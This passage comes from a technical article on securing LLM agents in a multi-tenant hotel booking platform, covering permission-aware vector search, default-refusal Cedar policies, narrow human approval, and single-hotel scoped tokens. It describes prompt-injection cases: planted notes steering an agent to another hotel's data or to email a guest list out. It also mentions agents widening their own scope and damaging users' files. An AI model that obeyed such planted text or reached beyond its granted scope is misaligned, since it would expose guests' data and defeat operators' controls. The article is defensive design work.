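At 50,000 chunks, the agent finds almost nothing, although it doesn't leak any data. The amount it finds falls in exact proportion to the size of the collection, probably because the data is artificial, and the drop would be less regular in a real collection. The general problem is real, though, and *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) also reports that recall drops when most of the search effort goes to vectors the user can't access.

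Some vector databases can apply the permission filter during the search, which avoids the loss. Another solution is a separate index for each group of users, but a chunk that *m* groups share is then stored *m* times. This may suit hotels, since most of their documents belong to only one hotel. A chain's brand manual would be the exception, since 200 hotels would need 200 copies.

The stored vectors need protection too. Researchers have shown that software can reconstruct most of a text from its vector, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats anyone who can read the vector store as able to read the documents.

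### Policies that refuse by default

Some tools need a tenant argument. For example, a tool that moves a booking from hotel A to hotel B must be given the destination. For such tools, a platform can use a policy engine that, like ScopeGate, checks each proposed call against written rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial version. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks everything until an administrator writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A rule can limit the arguments the model wrote and use facts from the user's signed token, which the model can't change. On the booking platform, a rule could allow `move_booking` only if the call's destination is a hotel that the manager's token permits for transfers. The gateway also hides tools that the rules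 would always refuse, so the model never sees their descriptions.

Cedar's restricted form lets software analyse rules mathematically before anyone uses them. In one of AWS's examples, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition that limits the exception to orders above 200 items. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The analysis shows that the rule has become more permissive, but it can't determine whether the business wanted that.

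This is the vendor's own account, and it includes no measurements. The gateway also protects only the calls that go through it. Still, refusing calls by default has a clear advantage over trying to list every bad one. According to SANS and AWS guidance summarised by Help Net Security, default refusal is the most critical pattern for agent security because it keeps working when the model misbehaves.

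Using Cedar doesn't guarantee this behaviour, since an administrator can write a rule that allows everything. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns written instructions for a clinical agent into Cedar rules, starts with a rule that allows all actions and adds others that forbid some of them. Under such a policy, a new tool works for everyone until somebody forbids it. *Brain API* (2026) reports a related problem in an engine that allowed requests by default, under which Cedar policies would have let through anything they didn't explicitly forbid. The developers changed the engine and compared it with Cedar on 81 requests, of which it wrongly refused three and wrongly allowed none.

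The safest engines also refuse calls when they lack information. The procedure in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) refuses a call if the agent's identity is invalid, the tool is unknown or the policy is missing.

### Approving a call that crosses tenants

A manager sometimes needs to compare two hotels for legitimate reasons, and a system that always refuses would prevent this. Besides allowing or refusing a call, a policy engine can refer it to a person. In *MasDrift* (2026), the software that checks each call can require confirmation from the user. *OpenKedge* (2026) marks certain Cedar rules so that a matching request goes to a person.

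People are poor at reviewing agents' actions when they have to do it often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and finds that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the agent was about to do. Some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work, so a history of approvals isn't good evidence of trust.

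Approval therefore has to be rare. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) rejects requiring approval for every step of a database agent's work, because the number of requests grows with each question and query. On the booking platform, reads within hotel A can proceed without approval, and only a call that reaches another hotel should wait for it.

What the manager approves should be equally narrow. Some coding agents, including Gemini CLI and Codex, already ask the user to grant one specific extension of their permissions, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A comparable request for a hotel might work like this:

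1. The agent asks for a comparison of tomorrow's occupancy at hotels A and B.
2. The server checks that the manager may see both hotels and that their owners allow the comparison. If not, it refuses, whatever the manager would say.
3. The platform shows her a page that names both hotels, the data and the date. Ordinary software writes this text from the platform's own records.
4. If she agrees, the server issues a token for that one comparison, which expires within minutes.
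5. The tool returns the two totals and no guest's details.

The agent shouldn't write the text of the approval page, because a planted note could then supply a convincing reason for the call, such as a shared shuttle bus. The page also has to come from the platform rather than the customer's application, which a compromised caller could change. A second proof of identity would make it harder for someone else to approve the call at the approver's unlocked computer.

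An operator with 200 hotels may compare them all day and would soon approve every request without reading it. A fixed report that returns only totals would work better for that customer than repeated approval requests, because an agent following injected instructions could get nothing but the totals from it.

### One hotel per session

The five rules still allow the agent to reach hotel B because the manager's entitlement includes it. AWS advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its entitlements allow. The most direct remedy is to give the agent a smaller entitlement than the manager's.

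When she starts work in hotel A, she picks it from a menu, as she would on the ordinary web page. The platform then gives the agent a short-lived token for hotel A alone, instead of her own token. The agent can now reach only Rows(A). At 5,000 reservations per hotel, that means 5,000 rows instead of 15,000, or instead of a million for the operator with 200 hotels. If the agent follows the planted note and requests hotel B's arrivals, it gets nothing. The same happens if the model picks the wrong hotel by mistake.

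The platform must keep this limit where the agent can't change it. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud SQL remote MCP server* explains that without protocol sessions, every request has to carry all the information the server needs. A signed token can identify the hotel in each request. A handle is less safe because the model could replace hotel A's handle with hotel B's. The agent also mustn't have access to the manager's original token or to any tool that switches hotels. Given the scope changes in the hotel experiment, developers should expect agents to find a way to switch hotels if one exists.

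The agent also needs separate memory for each hotel. Otherwise, if it works in hotel A in the morning and hotel B in the afternoon, its saved notes and earlier conversation can carry A's data into B's session without any call to the database.

Single-hotel sessions make some work slower. If the manager asks for the arrivals at whichever hotel the Rossi party has booked, an agent confined to hotel A can't find a booking at hotel B. The platform could offer her a search page that returns only the hotel's name, and she could then start a session for that hotel. Developers should also test the speed of the single-hotel case, because in the measurements above the application module was slower for one hotel than for three. The database had chosen a different way to run the query.

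### Risks that remain within one hotel

An agent confined to hotel A can still misuse hotel A's data. A guest's note could lead it to look up another guest at the same hotel, and every tenant check would pass. Tools that return less data reduce this risk. An agent that prepares tomorrow's arrivals doesn't need last year's reservations, so its tool doesn't have to return them.

The design does not protect against wrong grants. If an administrator adds hotel D to the manager's account by mistake, the identity service signs a token that includes D, and the server correctly returns D's rows. Baig and colleagues compared the grants with the membership records in their database and found no disagreement, but both could contain the same mistake. Someone who knows which hotels the manager works for has to review the grants.

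Changes to records need separate protection, because the confinement argument covers only the rows that an agent reads. Row-level security can stop an agent from changing another hotel's rows, but it can't distinguish a malicious cancellation at hotel A from a proper one. A policy can limit how many bookings an agent may cancel in an hour, and the platform can require approval for large refunds. The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends backups that no one can alter, stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them, so the hotel can recover from damage the other controls don't prevent.

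Data can also leak through a channel the agent is meant to use. If the manager's agent can send email, planted text may lead it to send hotel A's guest list to an outsider, much as EchoLeak did with a company's documents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats access control as the primary defence because it limits what an agent can expose. For data the agent needs, the survey describes information-flow control, in which software labels data by sensitivity and blocks calls that would send it somewhere the label forbids. On the booking platform, the agent could email a guest about his own reservation but couldn't attach the arrivals list. Summaries and charts must also carry the labels of the data behind them, since a chart of hotel A's occupancy can reveal confidential figures without containing any database rows.
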